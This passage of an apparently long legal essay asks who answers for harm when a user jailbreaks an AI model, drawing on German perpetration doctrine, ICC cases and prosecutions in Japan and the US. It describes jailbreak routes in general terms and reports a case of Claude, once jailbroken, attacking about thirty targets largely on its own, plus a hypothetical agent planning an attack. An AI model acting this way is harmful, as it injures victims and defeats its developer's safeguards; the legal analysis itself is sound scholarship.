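# Who is responsible when a user jailbreaks an AI model into producing harm? Control, causation and the law

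## What happens when a user jailbreaks a model, and who could answer for the result?

Companies that offer AI chatbots and image generators try to keep them from producing certain things, such as fraudulent messages or sexual pictures of real people. Users sometimes get round these barriers, which is called jailbreaking. If the output is illegal, or someone uses it to hurt another person, the user who asked for it is the obvious one to blame, but the company built and ran the system and could expect that some people would try to jailbreak it. When several people are involved in a crime, lawyers have long had to work out who committed it, who only helped and, separately, who has to pay the victim. By December 2026, courts in China, Germany, England and the United States had decided cases, or had cases pending, that raise these questions about AI companies and their users.

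### The layers around a hosted model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into text or a picture. Most people never handle that file. They use a hosted model, which means they type into a website or an app, and a company runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answer. Because every request passes through those machines, the company can put safeguards at several points along the way.

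Developers build one safeguard into the model's weights during training. Human raters or other AI systems score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the raters reward refusals to write fraud scripts, the model learns to refuse such requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on misuse monitors for Google's Gemini models, describes this training as a first line of defence that does not yet stop all misuse. Leading models therefore also run behind filters, which are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Filters slow the service and use computing power, so a company that wants a fast, cheap product has a reason to run fewer of them.

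Two other safeguards, the system prompt and account monitoring, belong more to the service than to the model. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that whoever runs the service places ahead of every conversation. Monitoring lets the company cut off people who look malicious, but it misses some kinds of misuse and can get in the way of legitimate safety research, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

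Developers use several layers of safeguards because each one has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because a request that gets through one may still be stopped by the next.

### What a jailbreak is, and how long one takes

A jailbreak is an input to a model, or a change to the model itself, meant to make it produce what its safeguards are designed to prevent. Some jailbreaks use text that leads the model or a filter to treat a forbidden request as acceptable. Others require direct access to the model, usually to train it further until it stops refusing.

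The best public measurements of how much effort a jailbreak takes come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025. The institute is a government body whose experts attack leading systems with the companies' cooperation. In every system they tested, they found a jailbreak that worked across a range of malicious requests. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model, because a publicly known method still worked. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method.

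Both of those tests concerned biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended subjects. On other subjects, the testers often found the safeguards much easier to bypass, and some systems answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. The testers were also experts, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

Such figures partly measure the user's determination, but they also reflect the company's safeguards. The institute found that the strength of those safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company put into them, and hardly at all on how capable the model is. A user who gets through in a minute may have met a careless company, and the same user with the same aim might have needed a week with another company's system. Any argument that the user's effort should count for or against somebody has to account for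 the company's influence on how much effort was needed.

### What each party can change

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes the firm that trains a model, the firm that serves it to the public, the person who types the requests and the person who retrains the model after release. One company may fill the first two roles. For jailbreaks, it helps to add whoever devised the method.

The developer, meaning whoever trains and releases the model, decides what goes into the training data, how hard to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and how much access outsiders get. The decision about access matters most. If the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, it can fix a weakness for everyone at once. Once it publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall them or make anyone install an improved version.

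The operator runs a service on a model, whether or not it trained that model. A bank, for example, may be the operator of a customer-service bot built on a model it rents from a developer. Operators write the system prompt, can add their own filters, decide who may open an account and see what people ask for. They choose which model to build on but usually have little say over what it learned in training.

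The user of a hosted service controls only the words or pictures that go in and what happens to the output. The user of a downloaded model is also its operator, and can retrain it and switch off any filters that came with it. Ansari's analysis adds a case in between, where some companies let customers retrain a hosted model. The retraining can remove the model's own refusals, but the company's controls around the model stay in place.

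Someone who writes a jailbreak may never ask a model for anything illegal, but publishing the method lets anyone who copies it do in seconds what would otherwise take hours. Publication also puts the model's operator on notice. An operator that blocks a published method within a day is in a different position from one that leaves it working for six months, even if a user does the same thing with it in both cases.

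*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. All six make the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs follow the provider's rules, although users get neither information about how the model works nor control over it. Such a clause may matter if the company and the user sue each other, but it does not bind the victim, who never agreed to it.

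### A bank script and a colleague's picture

Suppose a user plans to telephone a pensioner and pose as the pensioner's bank. The user asks a hosted chatbot to write the script, and the chatbot refuses. The user then gets a script in one of four ways:

- **The reworded request.** The user phrases the request differently, once, and the chatbot complies.
- **The thirty hours.** The user works at it for thirty hours and finally finds a method that gets past every safeguard.
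- **The pasted prompt.** The user copies a jailbreak that a stranger has published, and it works.
- **The altered model.** The user gives up on the chatbot, downloads a model whose weights are public, and retrains it until it no longer refuses.

The user makes the call, the pensioner believes it, and 20,000 euros are gone.

This scenario is plausible, except perhaps for the thirty hours. Krook (2026) recounts in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that testers asked the chatbot Grok for a phishing email and got one aimed at elderly people. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that getting a scam script from most services should take much less than seven hours of expert work. The thirty-hour user is an extreme case, included because if effort ever moves responsibility away from the company, it should do so here.

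In another version, the service makes pictures. The user supplies a photograph of an adult colleague and asks for a sexual image of her. The service refuses, but the user gets the image by one of the same four routes. The user may send it round the office or never show it to anybody.

The two stories differ in when the wrong happens. The picture is an example of an output offence, which is complete once the output exists. The clearest example in current law is sexual imagery of children. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a German study by computer scientists, legal scholars and prosecutors, divides the sequence into the request, the generation of the image, and whatever the user then does with it. Germany punishes generating such material as well as possessing and distributing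 it, so the user has committed an offence before sharing anything. Rules on sexual images of adults vary by country, and in some places only sharing them is a crime. The picture example assumes a place where making the image is already a crime.

The bank script leads to downstream harm, meaning harm that somebody does later by using the output. The pensioner has lost nothing when the chatbot writes it. Some legal systems punish preparations for fraud, so the script itself could be an offence there, but the loss still depends on a telephone call, a lie and a bank transfer, and the company has no part in any of them. The user could also have written a passable script by hand, whereas few people could have made a convincing picture of the colleague without such a tool.

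German lawyers identify the perpetrator by control over the act, which roughly means directing the course of the offence. For the picture, the act is making the image, which the company's machines do at the user's request. For the fraud, the act is the deception, and the user speaks every word of it. A company could therefore plausibly share control over the making of the image but have no control over the phone call, even though the same user got past the same safeguards in the same way.

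### Guilt, and who pays

A criminal conviction normally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American practitioners. Criminal law also distinguishes the perpetrator, who commits the offence, from the accomplice, who instigates or assists it. Under the German criminal code, a person can be a perpetrator by acting alone, jointly with others, or through another person who serves as an instrument. German lawyers call the last of these indirect perpetration.

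The law distinguishes between states of mind. The user in the example has plain intent, whichever of the four routes led to the script, because the user wants the pensioner's money. Nobody at the chatbot company wants that, but an executive might learn that fraudsters are getting bank scripts out of the service, see that people may well lose their savings, accept this and change nothing. This may be conditional intent, which in Germany is enough for many offences. An executive who never had anyone check whether the service writes such scripts seems closer to negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take.

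In Germany negligence is a crime only where a statute expressly makes it one, and the ordinary offence of fraud has no negligent form. An accomplice must also act with intent. So an executive who was merely careless, however careless, is not guilty of the fraud on the pensioner as either perpetrator or accomplice. American law, if anything, requires more to convict an accomplice. Just Security's guide concludes from past prosecutions that knowing about the misuse of a service and staying indifferent is generally not enough, and that the helper must mean to further the crime.

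Who can be prosecuted depends on the country. Only a human being can commit a crime under German law, so prosecutors there would have to charge the person legally responsible for an AI company rather than the company itself. English courts can convict a company based on the acts and state of mind of its senior people, and American prosecutors can charge a company directly. The model itself cannot be prosecuted anywhere because, as Krook observes, it has no legal personality and, as far as current law is concerned, no mind that could be guilty.

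In a compensation claim, the victim sues to recover the loss, and a company can be the defendant in all four countries. Carelessness is often enough for liability, and in England and the United States the claimant has a lighter burden of proof than a prosecutor. Suing the company may be the pensioner's only way to get any money, since the caller may be untraceable or broke. The company will most likely reply that the user's deliberate fraud was an intervening act, meaning a later act by someone else that ends the company's causal responsibility. The claim is even harder if the user altered a downloaded model, and the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes it as unclear who should be accountable in that case.

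Splitting responsibility also means different things in criminal and civil cases. In a criminal case, one person's guilt does not reduce another's. Even if the user is wholly guilty of making the colleague's picture, the company's managers may be guilty as well or not guilty at all. In a civil case, a court that holds both the user and the company liable can divide the 20,000 euros between them, eighty to twenty or in any other proportion, which lawyers call apportionment. A user's thirty hours of work might therefore change how the money is divided without affecting anyone's guilt, or the reverse.

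How should the user and the company behind the model share responsibility for the picture and the pensioner's loss, and does the answer depend on how much effort the user had to make?

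## What does it mean to control a criminal act?

The most influential answer comes from Claus Roxin (1931–2025), a German criminal lawyer. In *Täterschaft und Tatherrschaft* (roughly "Perpetration and Control over the Act", 1963), Roxin argued that when several people contribute to one crime, the perpetrator is the central figure and the rest are accomplices. For most offences, the central figure is whoever controls the act, meaning the person who can decide whether and how it goes ahead, and who can call it off.

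The idea of control predates Roxin. MTR Legal's *Control over the Act*, a law firm's lexicon entry, credits it mainly to Hans Welzel, an older German scholar. Roxin divided it into three forms: control by one's own act, control through another person's will, and joint control. These closely match section 25 of the German Criminal Code, although that section dates from 1975 and never mentions control. CJAD's *Individual criminal responsibility*, a page in a University of Nottingham database, gives an English text of the section, which defines a principal (another word for perpetrator) as anyone who "commits the offence himself or through another". The section's second paragraph adds people who commit it jointly.

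### Three forms of control

The simplest form of control is carrying out the act oneself. Someone who shoots and kills a neighbour, intending to kill, controls the killing, even if the neighbour's brother suggested it and stands to inherit the house. In the language of section 25, the shooter commits the offence "himself".

With control through another's will, the perpetrator stays in the background and gets somebody else to do the deed. This is indirect perpetration, the "through another" of section 25. In BGH (1994), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, the judges list the main ways in which Roxin thought this could happen:

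- The person in the background coerces the other, for example by threatening a bank clerk's child until the clerk empties the safe.
- The person in the background creates or exploits a mistake. A doctor hands a nurse a syringe of poison and says that it holds a painkiller.
- The person in the background commands an organised apparatus of power, such as a secret police force, whose members are so easy to replace that it hardly matters which of them obeys.

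The "other" in section 25 is a human being. Coco (2026) reports in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that most international lawyers regard AI as a tool rather than an agent. On that view, a person who uses a model to commit a crime would be more like the gunman than the doctor.

Joint control arises when people divide the work of a crime. One robber holds a gun on the bank's staff while another empties the safe. Neither commits the whole robbery, but each could make it fail by walking out. Under section 25(2), each is liable for all of it. Roxin required a joint plan and an essential contribution made while the crime was under way. German courts are less strict about timing and can accept a weighty contribution to the preparations, so a gang leader who plans the robbery and stays at home may still be a joint perpetrator.

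For crimes that consist in breaking a special duty, Roxin identified the perpetrator by who owes the duty rather than by who has control. Control is also hard to apply when someone fails to prevent a harm, since a person who does nothing is hardly directing events. MTR Legal describes control in such cases as a legal duty to prevent the result together with the power to do so. An operator that watches users misuse its service and leaves it running would raise the question of whether it had both.

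### The Cat King

The case of the doctor and the nurse is easy because the nurse is innocent. Cases are harder when the person who commits the act is also guilty. Kretschmer's *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (2020) recounts an especially strange one, which the Federal Court decided in 1988.

A woman, H, and a man, P, lived with R, who was suggestible and in love with H. They used acting tricks, fake clairvoyance and mystical rituals to persuade R that a being called the Cat King had embodied evil for thousands of years and was threatening the world. In 1986 H learned that a former boyfriend had married, and out of jealousy she wanted his wife dead. P, who wanted to be rid of a rival, tacitly went along with it. H told R that the Cat King demanded the wife as a human sacrifice and would otherwise destroy millions of people.

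R understood that this would be murder and looked for a way out by citing the Fifth Commandment. H and P answered that the commandment did not apply, because the order was divine and they had to save humanity. R then went to the woman's flower shop, asked for roses, and stabbed her with a knife P had supplied. Other people came to her aid and she survived. The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder. It sentenced R to nine years and ordered a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

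The Federal Court held R guilty. R believed the danger was real, but German law never allows anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, however many. R was therefore mistaken about what the law permits, and because R could have avoided the mistake, it was not a defence, though such a mistake can reduce a sentence.

The judges decided that H and P had committed the crime "through" R, even though R was also guilty. They declined to lay down a fixed rule and looked instead at the kind and extent of R's mistake and at how strongly H and P had influenced R. H and P had deliberately planted the delusion and used it to set off and steer the attack, so R was their instrument.

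Many German scholars think that this is a contradiction. Under what they call the responsibility principle, a person whom a court punishes as a responsible perpetrator cannot also be somebody else's tool. H and P would then be instigators. Kretschmer agrees, partly because people can know in advance how the principle applies to them, whereas the court's test depends on weighing the facts of each case. Treating H and P as instigators would also usually not reduce their punishment, since an instigator in Germany faces the same range of sentences as the perpetrator.

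In this case, though, it would have mattered whether H and P were perpetrators or instigators. The prosecution could not prove that they had intended R to attack by stealth, which was one of the things that made the attack attempted murder. They could be guilty of attempted murder as perpetrators because of their own base motives, but on the German courts' reading of the code, as instigators they would have been guilty only in connection with manslaughter, the lesser offence.

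The court's best argument is that R did not see that the killing was wrong, whether or not R could have known better. Whether R could have avoided the mistake bears heavily on R's guilt, but much less on how firmly H and P controlled R.

### Orders at the East German border

The 1994 judgment went further, because it concerned people who acted under no delusion. Seven people had died trying to leave East Germany between 1971 and 1989, five killed by mines and two shot by border guards. The defendants had sat on the National Defence Council, which directed the country's defence and security. They were a former defence minister, the council's secretary and a regional party chief. The annual orders to the border troops needed the council's decisions as their basis. Those orders required the troops to prevent escapes by any means, and allowed for a refugee's death if nothing else worked.

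The trial court had convicted the minister and the secretary of instigating manslaughter and the party chief of assisting it. It reasoned that the soldier with the rifle had the final decision on whether and how to shoot, and that officers could have switched off the mines if necessary. The Federal Court instead found all three guilty of manslaughter as indirect perpetrators. It also raised the party chief's total sentence, which included punishment for other offences, from four and a half years to five years and one month.

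The judges largely accepted the responsibility principle. If someone acts without any mistake and with full responsibility, the person behind them is normally not a perpetrator. But the judges made an exception where the background person's contribution leads almost automatically to the crime. The exception requires an organisation whose structure creates conditions in which that contribution sets off regular processes. The background person must know this, exploit the readiness of the people below to carry out the act, and want the result as the product of his or her own action.

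The judges thought that leaders in this position often have more control over events than someone who uses a deceived or insane person to commit a crime. The comparison is persuasive because a doctor's plan would fail if the nurse noticed something odd about the syringe and refused, whereas the army had other guards if one refused.

The two cases also show that control does not always require much effort. H and P had to manipulate R with tricks, rituals and oaths, while the council members attended meetings and made decisions that others carried out through the chain of command. The Federal Court found control in both cases. Effort can therefore be evidence of control, but its absence is only weak evidence against it.

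The judges thought the same reasoning could apply to organised crime and commercial companies. The court repeated the test in BGH (1999), a judgment on members of the Politburo, the top committee of East Germany's ruling party. Kretschmer reports that the test has become settled practice in business cases as well.

Roxin and most German scholars apply the doctrine to criminal states and mafias but not to lawful companies, because they think a leader can count on obedience only in an organisation that operates outside the law. Kretschmer argues that a mafia member obeys out of fear and expects to go unpunished, whereas an employee whose board orders bribes can refuse and report it, and labour law protects the employee from dismissal. Managers who give such orders can still be instigators or joint perpetrators.

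Kretschmer's argument seems right about a well-run company, though perhaps less so about one where refusing an order reliably ends a career. Either way, the doctrine depends on a chain of command, and customers are not part of a company's chain of command.

### Wanting the crime as one's own

Roxin was writing against the older subjective theory, which uses participants' attitudes to distinguish perpetrators, who want the crime as their own, from accomplices, who want it as someone else's. In a notorious 1940 decision, the Reichsgericht, the Federal Court's predecessor, held that a woman who had drowned her sister's newborn baby with her own hands might be only an accomplice if she had done it for her sister's sake.

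The Federal Court took the same approach to Bohdan Staschinsky, a Soviet KGB agent who killed two Ukrainian exiles in Munich, in 1957 and 1959, with a device that sprayed poison gas. He later defected and confessed. In October 1962 the court convicted him as an accomplice of the officials who had ordered the killings and sentenced him to eight years in prison. On Roxin's theory this is plainly wrong, because Staschinsky carried out both killings himself. As Kruse points out in *Zweierlei Maß für NS-Täter?*, a 1978 article on trials of Nazi criminals, he had full control over the act.

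The court did try to limit the effect of its ruling. It held that people who willingly give in to political incitement to murder, silence their consciences and make somebody else's criminal aims their own are normally perpetrators. Kruse argues that lower courts lost sight of this and used the judgment to justify lenient sentences for Nazi killers. A perpetrator of murder received a mandatory life sentence, while an accomplice could get as little as three years.

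Two of Kruse's examples, both earlier than the Staschinsky case, concern staff at Buchenwald concentration camp who killed on orders. Heinrich Emde had joined in shooting Soviet prisoners. In 1953 a court in Kassel convicted him as an accomplice, finding that he had wholly subordinated his will to his superiors, and sentenced him to eight years. Martin Sommer had killed 25 prisoners by injection on the commandant's instructions. In 1958 a court in Bayreuth convicted him as a murderer, finding that he had controlled the killings from beginning to end and had made the orders his own cause.

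Emde took part once, apparently as a stand-in, while Sommer killed repeatedly and alone. Kruse also chose the cases deliberately and does not offer them as a representative sample. Still, it is hard to see how a judge could reliably establish whether a gunman wanted the crime to be his own or someone else's, and Kruse worries that judges fall back on their own sympathies.

Since 1975, the words "commits the offence himself" have made a result like Staschinsky's very difficult to justify. The subjective theory still has influence, though. MTR Legal describes current practice as combining both approaches, with control as the main criterion, and the 1994 judgment requires the person in the background to want the result as their own doing.

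### Innocent agents in the common law

English and American lawyers reach part of the same result without a general theory of control. Under their doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime by means of an innocent person is the principal offender. In the classic English case, *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and called it medicine. The nurse left it unused on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the dose herself.

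An agent may be innocent because they are too young or insane, or because they do not know the relevant facts. That covers Roxin's deceived nurse and some of the coerced clerks. But the doctrine normally does not apply when the agent is guilty. An English court would probably treat H and P as accomplices who had procured R's crime, and would have no obvious way to treat the Defence Council members as principals in the shootings.

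English judges have also had less need to stretch the category. Under a statute of 1861, a court can try and punish an accomplice as a principal offender. American federal law has a similar rule, which also covers anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the person causing it had done it directly. The distinction between principal and accomplice therefore matters less for punishment in those countries than the distinction between perpetrator and helper does in Germany, where a helper must receive a sentence from a lower range.

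### The theory in The Hague

Courts outside Germany have also used Roxin's ideas. In 2009 Peru's Supreme Court convicted the country's former president, Alberto Fujimori, as an indirect perpetrator who acted through an organised apparatus of power. The court that has used Roxin's ideas most is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences.

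The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly with another or through another. According to the text on CJAD's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, this last form applies "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". When the German parliament wrote section 25, it deliberately left open whether the other person could also be guilty. The treaty's drafters settled the question, so at the ICC there can be a perpetrator behind a guilty perpetrator.

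The court's first trial concerned joint control. Thomas Lubanga led an armed group in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2012 the judges convicted him of war crimes for recruiting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. They found that he and others had a common plan to build an army, that the plan would lead to the recruitment of children in the ordinary course of events, and that his contribution to it was essential.

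The prosecution relied on control through an organisation in its case against Germain Katanga, another militia leader from Ituri, over a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro. The trial judges accepted control as the test for perpetrators, but the evidence did not convince them that Katanga could give the fighters orders and count on them to obey. In 2014 a majority instead convicted him as an accessory for contributing to a group's crimes, including by helping to supply the group with weapons.

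Two ICC judges rejected the theory altogether. One of them, the English judge Adrian Fulford, voted to convict Lubanga but wrote separately that the control test had no basis in the treaty's wording. He thought the test served a purpose in Germany, where a participant's category determines the range of sentences, but not at the ICC, where the category has no such effect. He also objected to requiring an essential contribution, because judges would have to speculate about how events would have unfolded without the accused. On his reading, a joint perpetrator must have contributed to the crime, but the contribution need not be essential.

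The Belgian judge Christine Van den Wyngaert took a similar view in the case of Mathieu Ngudjolo, originally Katanga's co-defendant, whom the court acquitted in 2012. She argued that a court for the whole world should not rely on one country's legal doctrine, and doubted that anyone in Congo could have known from the treaty that it contained such an elaborate form of liability. She also saw no reason to assume that a perpetrator is always more blameworthy than an accomplice.

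Despite these objections, the ICC's appeal judges approved the control approach in Lubanga's case in December 2014. Rutgers' *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Neha Jain, describes it as the court's governing precedent. Scholars continue to criticise it. In *Reflections on Indirect (Co-)Perpetration through an Organization*, Orozco López and Silva Santaularia (2022) find serious shortcomings in both Roxin's account of organised power and the ICC's version.

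Fulford's point about sentencing is the most important one for courts outside The Hague. The German theory helps German judges make a choice that their code requires. Courts elsewhere can use the theory to identify who controlled events, but they would need some further reason to attach legal consequences to the answer.

### Carelessness and percentages

Roxin's theory applies only to people who act intentionally. Conditional intent can be enough, and the Defence Council's policy was to accept deaths rather than seek them for their own sake. MTR Legal notes that courts do not apply the control criterion to negligent offences but use other principles to attribute responsibility.

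German law does not distinguish between perpetrators and accomplices in crimes of negligence. If several people's carelessness causes a death, each person who broke a duty of care and could have foreseen the death may be guilty of negligent homicide as a perpetrator.

If an engineer at an AI company carelessly leaves a filter switched off and a user exploits the gap, the engineer is guilty only if the carelessness is itself an offence, no matter how much control the engineer had over the user's act.

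The theory also ranks people's roles in a crime without measuring each person's share of responsibility. Two guards shot and killed a 20-year-old at the Berlin Wall in December 1984, one of the seven deaths in the 1994 case. German courts convicted the guards as perpetrators in their own trial and later convicted the council members as perpetrators of the same killing. The judges remarked that responsibility often grows with distance from the scene of the crime, but they did not quantify anyone's share.

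If the young man's family had sued the guards and the council members for compensation, a judge applying Roxin's theory would have found that all of them were perpetrators. The theory gives no basis for deciding whether to divide the damages evenly or ninety to ten.

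## Is the jailbreaking user the perpetrator of what the model produces?

In the bank fraud, the user is a perpetrator on any theory, because the user controls the telephone call and the lie just as fully as if the script had come from a library book.

The picture of the colleague is harder, because the offence there is making the image, and the user supplies only a photograph and some words, from which somebody else's computers generate it. To be a perpetrator under section 25 of the German code without a human partner, the user must have made the picture either "himself" or "through another". Most writers on AI and criminal law think one of these applies, but they disagree about which.

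### A tool or another person

In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed treating an AI system like a young child or a mentally ill person whom somebody sends to commit a crime. The sender is responsible for the crime, which the child commits without guilt. German lawyers would call this indirect perpetration, the same form of liability that applies to the doctor in the poisoned syringe case, and some German and Turkish scholars have taken up the idea. It seems to suit jailbreaks especially well, because many of them mislead the model about the purpose of a request, much as the doctor misleads the nurse.

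Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Würzburg, argues for three reasons that a person who manipulates an AI system is not an indirect perpetrator. An indirect perpetrator controls somebody else's will, and present systems have no will to control. What a system does is not an "act" in criminal law. Section 25 also requires a human being, which a system is not. On this view, the person who manipulates a system changes its output but does not dominate anybody.

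Kızılırmak also points out that supporters of the idea contradict each other. Some would apply it only to simple systems that follow their programming, others only to highly autonomous ones. Hallevy himself compares an AI system to a screwdriver, but a burglar who uses a screwdriver commits the burglary directly, not *through* the screwdriver.

Coco comes to the same conclusion about international crimes, writing of an AI system: "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." One of Coco's examples is close to a jailbreak. A cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy, unaware of this, uses the system and hits civilians. Like someone who jailbreaks a hosted model, the specialist neither owns nor runs the system and has turned it against its owner's wishes. Coco would treat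 the specialist as a direct perpetrator, like someone who pulls a trigger, provided that corrupting the data counts as an attack.

Coco notes that another scholar, Marco Sassòli, classes such a case as indirect perpetration. This has some merit, since the officers who launch the weapon are people acting in ignorance. But in the case of the colleague's picture, there is normally no such person between the request and the image.

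The label makes little practical difference, as Coco says, because the human is a perpetrator either way. It would matter a great deal if the law came to treat the model as a responsible agent. If the user had talked a human artist into making the picture, the artist would be the perpetrator and the user only an instigator. The user of a model is a perpetrator partly because nobody else decides to make this particular image. More capable models will not change that unless legislators or courts give them legal standing.

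Kızılırmak cautions that criminal law does not make one person liable merely because another cannot be punished, so the user must independently satisfy the definition of the offence. This is easy to show for the picture, since the user's request causes the image to exist and the user wants it to.

### Two prosecutions

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, of creating a computer virus with generative AI. This was Japan's first conviction for a crime involving generative AI, according to *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024), a post on DataBreaches.Net. Prosecutors asked for four years in prison, and the court imposed three, suspended for four years.

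Asia News Network's *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* reports that Hayashi questioned several AI systems in March 2023 and combined their answers into a program meant to encrypt a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency. He told the police that he wanted to make money and thought he could do anything if he asked AI. He seems never to have used the program. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that the judge called his motives selfish but suspended the sentence because he had confessed and shown remorse.

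The case may not have involved a jailbreak. The Japanese magazine Friday suspected that Hayashi had used a system of unknown origin that lacked the usual restrictions. Because he admitted the offence, the court had little reason to ask whether he or the AI had created the virus. Still, the conviction shows that a court can punish a user for an output offence even if the output has harmed nobody.

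U.S. prosecutors have charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with producing, distributing and possessing sexual images of children made with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. They also charged him with sending such images to a 15-year-old boy. He faced a maximum of 70 years in prison on all four charges, according to the Department of Justice press release *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* (May 2024). GZERO Media (2024) described these as the first federal charges over such material made entirely by AI.

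PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a comment by a child-protection group, says that Anderegg modified the model. That makes him similar to the user in the bank example who downloads a model and retrains it. Prosecutors charged him as the producer of the images, relying on the specific text prompts found on his devices.

On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the reason was that, under Supreme Court precedent, the constitution protects a person who keeps obscene but wholly virtual images at home. The ruling did not depend on who had made the images. It left the other three charges in place, so Anderegg had been neither convicted nor sentenced.

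The ruling illustrates that a user can have complete control over an image and still commit no offence by keeping it. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, notes a similar limit in European Union law. Creating child sexual abuse material is a crime in itself, but for most other content offences, including those about intimate images of adults, someone must distribute the content.

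### What the jailbreak adds

Panattoni calls the deliberate use of AI to commit a crime a "malicious interaction" and regards it as the easy case, in which the user is directly responsible. A jailbreak makes it easier to prove that the user acted deliberately. Someone who gets an illegal picture from one clumsy request may plausibly call it an accident, but that is much less plausible for someone who was refused and then spent an evening getting around the refusal. Krook notes that the prompts and chat logs can be used as evidence.

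But a jailbreak proves only that the user wanted to get past the safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute do this as their job, and other people do it out of curiosity. The prosecution still has to prove intent to commit the offence. In the picture case, the request itself shows that intent. The reliance on Anderegg's prompts suggests that purpose can also be proved without a jailbreak.

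A second argument is about control rather than intent. In a hosted AI service, the model's training and the filters around it are the nearest equivalent to a nurse who refuses to give the injection. Once the user gets past them, little else can stop the picture, and the user decides whether it is made and roughly what it shows. This is close to Roxin's description of the central figure.

A jailbreak helps to prove the user's intent but does little to establish control over what the model produces. A user who rewords a request once, a user who works for thirty hours and a user whose request meets no resistance all end up with the same power over the picture the model generates. If defeating the safeguards were what gave a user control, people who used services with the weakest safeguards would be the least likely to be perpetrators. The jailbreak may matter more for the company's role, because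 the user has overridden the company's decision about what its system should produce.

### Chance, expertise and long unsupervised runs

The same request to an AI model can produce different results each time, and even the developer cannot fully explain why. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, therefore doubts that deliberate misuse is as simple as most writers assume. Intent requires knowledge as well as will, and users who do not understand how the system works cannot be certain, or even think it very likely, that it will do what they want.

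The usual answer is that people who aim at a result intend it even when they expect to fail. A poor marksman who fires at an enemy from a great distance, hoping to kill, is a murderer if the shot kills. Kızılırmak similarly argues that a killer who uses a defective drug need not know exactly how it works. The user who wants the colleague's picture can also look at each attempt and ask again until one is good enough. Sachoulidou's objection is stronger where the user did not aim at the harm and had only a vague idea that the model might produce something bad.

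Japanese police investigated a man for copying images that someone else had made with Stable Diffusion. The maker said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts, and the police concluded that he owned the copyright, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. His effort apparently made the machine's output his own work, despite the role of chance. But copyright protects creative choices, while an offence of making an illegal image requires no creativity, so a single short prompt could be enough to commit it.

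The model may also supply expertise that the user lacks. *Friday* reported that Hayashi had no special knowledge of computing. If a skilled human programmer had knowingly written the virus for him, that programmer would have been a perpetrator, perhaps the main one. But the knowledge that matters for perpetration is mostly knowledge of what one is doing, and Hayashi knew that he was making ransomware. Similarly, the doctor controls the nurse by knowing that the syringe contains poison, and would do so even without knowing any pharmacology.

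AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, pose the most serious difficulty. Krook argues that an agent is no longer a mere tool, because the user delegates to it as a landlord delegates to a letting agent. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had jailbroken its model Claude and used it against about thirty targets, succeeding against a few. According to Anthropic, Claude did most of the work with little human direction.

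Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each (the user, the agent, the developer and any people the agent hires). Of the twenty combinations, Krook finds only the user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime clearly liable. Leaving a process to run does not in itself end a person's control over it. The mines on the East German border killed people without anyone deciding at that moment to kill them, and the Federal Court still found the council members to be perpetrators.

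Indirect perpetration does apply when an AI agent hires people. Krook imagines a jailbroken agent that plans a terrorist attack and pays strangers to run harmless-looking errands, such as buying fertiliser or renting storage space. The strangers are people who know nothing of the plan, so the user acts through them in the ordinary legal sense.

Krook says that a user who merely gives the orders would be liable as an accessory or for conspiracy, but this seems wrong if nobody else is in on the plan. Accessory liability requires a guilty principal, or at least someone else's crime to assist, and conspiracy requires a second person who agrees to it. A user with only an AI agent and unwitting helpers has neither, and is better described as the principal.

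### Output that goes beyond what the user wanted

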